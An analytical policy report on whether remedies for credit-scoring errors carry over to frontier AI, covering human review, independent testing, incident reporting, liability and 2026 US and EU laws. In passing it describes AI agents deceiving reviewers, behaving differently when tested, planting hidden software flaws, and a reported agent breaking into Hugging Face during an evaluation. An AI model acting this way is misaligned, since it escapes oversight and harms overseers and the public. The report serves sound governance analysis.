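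Real staff can do better than students in a simulator. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline where a software fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though overriding the software could require a supervisor's approval. They also had information that the score did not reflect, such as what the caller had said. A loan officer who sees only the same false credit file as the software has no such extra information.

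In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them, and that requiring a reviewer can make a faulty system look acceptable. The AI Act tries to address this by requiring that overseers be able to stay alert to the danger of trusting the software too much. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), organisations that use high-risk systems must still ensure that their overseers are competent. But a competent reviewer also needs enough time, evidence from outside the system and permission to reject its output.

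For frontier agents, the first limit on human review is time. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, each day's checks take 83 hours. A deceptive agent can also choose what the reviewer sees, a problem that doesn't arise with credit files. Human approval makes more sense for a few decisions with large consequences, such as whether to release a model. Brauner and Chan want human approval for critical decisions in general, and would rule out some uses altogether, such as lethal autonomous weapons.

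### Independent testing

Outside tests have worked well for present harms. The FTC's study, for example, sampled enough people to estimate the share with a costly error to within about 1.4 percentage points. There is also evidence that publishing the results changes what companies do. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested face analysis software from three companies after an earlier audit had found it much less accurate for darker-skinned women. All three had released new versions, which cut the error rate for that group by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies not in the first audit still had error rates of 23% and 31% for the same group.

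An auditor who depends on the organisation being audited for information can do harm, though, as the Ombudsman's misinformed report on Robodebt did. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill on frontier AI, would avoid part of this problem. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, which describes the bill as introduced in July, licensed verifiers would have access to the largest developers' unredacted records at any time.

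An auditor's independence also depends partly on who pays for the audit. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars an auditor and a developer from holding a financial interest in each other, but allows the developer to pay for the audit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent.

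Catastrophic failures are harder to test for because they should be rare. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n, which is 0.3% after 1,000 tests. A lender could accept that rate, but an agent that carries out a million tasks a day might fail 3,000 of them.

This calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in use as it did in the tests. A scorecard does, because it gives the same points to the same file wherever it runs. Ordinary software can be built to cheat, as when Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions only when they detected a laboratory test. A capable AI model might learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. The FRONTIER Act makes some cases of this kind reportable, namely those in which a model deceives its developer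 to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and thereby shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Outside testing is still worth having for advanced AI, because a failed test is strong evidence of danger. A pass means less, since the testers may simply have missed the problem.

### Incident reporting

Consumer credit has nothing quite like an air accident report. The closest equivalent is the CFPB's complaint database, whose published results let ProPublica discover that Experian had almost stopped granting relief. In Robodebt, by contrast, tribunal rulings against averaging did little for other claimants because they were not published.

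Incident reporting suits catastrophic risk better than most remedies do because it can begin with near misses. A regulator that hears about ten failed break-ins by AI agents may be able to prevent the eleventh from succeeding. But its usefulness depends on what counts as an incident. OpenAI disclosed in July that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report it.

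Some exception is justified, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and would otherwise have to report every successful test. But the exception should end when a test affects someone outside it. The FRONTIER Act is better on this point. It excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke, but it lists loss of control as a separate kind of incident and does not apply the exclusion there. It would also require large developers to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

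Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident can include a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a credit model that discriminated could qualify. The American FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk is much narrower. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. A frontier model that wrongly rejected a million loan applicants would almost certainly not meet that definition.

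### Liability

Liability compensates victims and gives companies a reason to be careful. It has compensated victims fairly well, though slowly, as the settlements over Robodebt and MiDAS show.

The record on prevention is worse. Six years before Ramirez, Sandra Cortez had trouble buying a car because TransUnion's software had matched her to someone with a different birth date on the same government list. She sued and won, and a federal appeals court upheld the finding against TransUnion in 2010. The company was still not checking birth dates when Ramirez went to the Nissan dealer the following year. Losing one lawsuit evidently cost it less than improving the product would have, and it took a class action to make the sums large enough to matter.

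The threat of a lawsuit is too weak a deterrent when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for, and nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $500 million. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it reason to spend only a twentieth of what the risk would justify on prevention.

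Penalties that apply before any disaster avoid this problem. The FRONTIER Act would fine developers up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking its rules on safety plans, audits and reports, even if no one had been harmed. A single violation fined at the maximum rate for a year would cost $365 million, which would hurt a company with revenue of $2 billion but is only 0.7% of revenue for one that takes in $50 billion. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

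Public penalties are especially important in the United States because, under the ruling in TransUnion v. Ramirez, people whom a dangerous model has put at risk but not yet hurt may be unable to claim damages in federal court. They might still get a court order to prevent the harm. Emergency powers over frontier models are also meant to prevent harm before it happens.

### Where the assumptions fail

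Remedies for credit errors work only if someone notices the harm, it affects an identifiable person, and someone can put it right. These conditions do not always hold even for present-day harms. A tenant may never learn why a landlord chose someone else, and Dutch parents who lost custody of their children cannot get back the years they spent apart.

Remedies for individual complaints depend on harm that is visible, falls on particular people and can be repaired. Catastrophic AI risk may meet none of these conditions. An agent that plants a hidden flaw in widely used software causes no visible harm until someone exploits it. Because the danger is spread over everyone, no individual has a special claim to be heard. If the flaw later brings down hospitals and power grids, apologies and refunds will repair little of the damage.

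Individual appeal therefore does not carry over to advanced AI. It is probably the most important remedy for someone like Rebecca Sheppard, but it begins only after someone has been wronged. Testing, reporting and penalties for unsafe conduct can all apply before anyone is harmed, so they do carry over, though each needs changes. The gateway claim holds mostly for methods of monitoring companies, rather than for rights given to the people they wrong.

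### The laws in December 2026

The EU's AI Act will require providers of credit-scoring systems to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, make human oversight possible and ensure adequate accuracy. Providers can generally check their own compliance without an outside body. Many lenders will also have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but now start on December 2, 2027. The official reasons for the delay, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), are that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities.

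The rules will cover a system already in use by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although this exemption is narrower for systems for public authorities. A bank could therefore keep an old scorecard outside the rules for years, and would have a reason not to improve it. The delay does not affect rights under data protection law, so Europeans can already rely on the *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet* rulings.

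In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI used in decisions about loans, jobs, housing and similar matters. As signed, it required companies to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination by AI systems that play a substantial part in these decisions. A company that turned someone down would have to give them the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where feasible. In 2025 legislators delayed the law's start from February to June 2026. They have also revised the law, so the 2024 text is a better guide to the remedies lawmakers had in mind than to what a Colorado lender must do now.

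Congress has passed no comparable law for frontier AI, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
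| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required | Models must meet government standards |
| Distinctive feature | Emergency orders, limited in time | A full licensing system | Liability for a model's unintended actions against outsiders, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

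The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the bills and currently the only one with a Republican sponsor. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as a minimum standard that states could add to, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Trahan's bill would originally have overridden state laws on the same subjects, but according to a revised summary from November, it would keep the stronger ones.

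Some states already have such laws. Tam reports in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that California has required incident reports since January 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. At the federal level, companies have signed a voluntary accord that includes outside audits. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire auditors.

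### Shared staff, powers and tests

If rules for present-day harms were building the institutions for advanced AI, the same regulators would be starting to handle both. This is happening to a limited extent in Europe. The AI Office oversees general-purpose models, and according to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act*, it now has sole charge of AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. A company that built a hiring tool on its own language model would answer to the AI Office for both. A bank that uses its own regression, or another company's model, would normally answer to national authorities.

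The two tracks are more separate in the United States. None of the three bills gives the work to the CFPB or builds on half a century of experience with credit files. The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, far more than any scorecard needs, and leaves general laws and rules on the use of AI unchanged. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, notes that the bill went to the House committee that writes consumer protection law, but a different committee handles credit reporting.

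State attorneys general are the main exception. They can already sue over credit reports and discriminatory lending, as Massachusetts did over Earnest's student loans. Under the FRONTIER Act, they could also choose to receive frontier developers' incident reports and seek penalties. An office that has obtained a scoring model from a reluctant lender would have some relevant experience but would still need to hire people who understand frontier models.

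Testing is the remedy that overlaps least between present harms and advanced AI. Checking a credit model means comparing its scores with whether borrowers later repaid, or comparing its approval rates across groups. Testing a frontier model means finding out whether it can break into computers, help make a weapon or evade control. Both kinds of tester need statistical skill and access to the real system, but someone trained only to check credit models could not test a frontier model for these abilities.

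The most useful lesson may be that rules depend on enforcement. The Fair Credit Reporting Act hardly changed in 2025, yet it protected people less once the CFPB had stopped most of its work. The Institute for Security and Technology warns of a similar weakness in plans to require testing of models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that would test the models, can enforce the requirement only if it has the staff and tools to keep up with every new frontier model.
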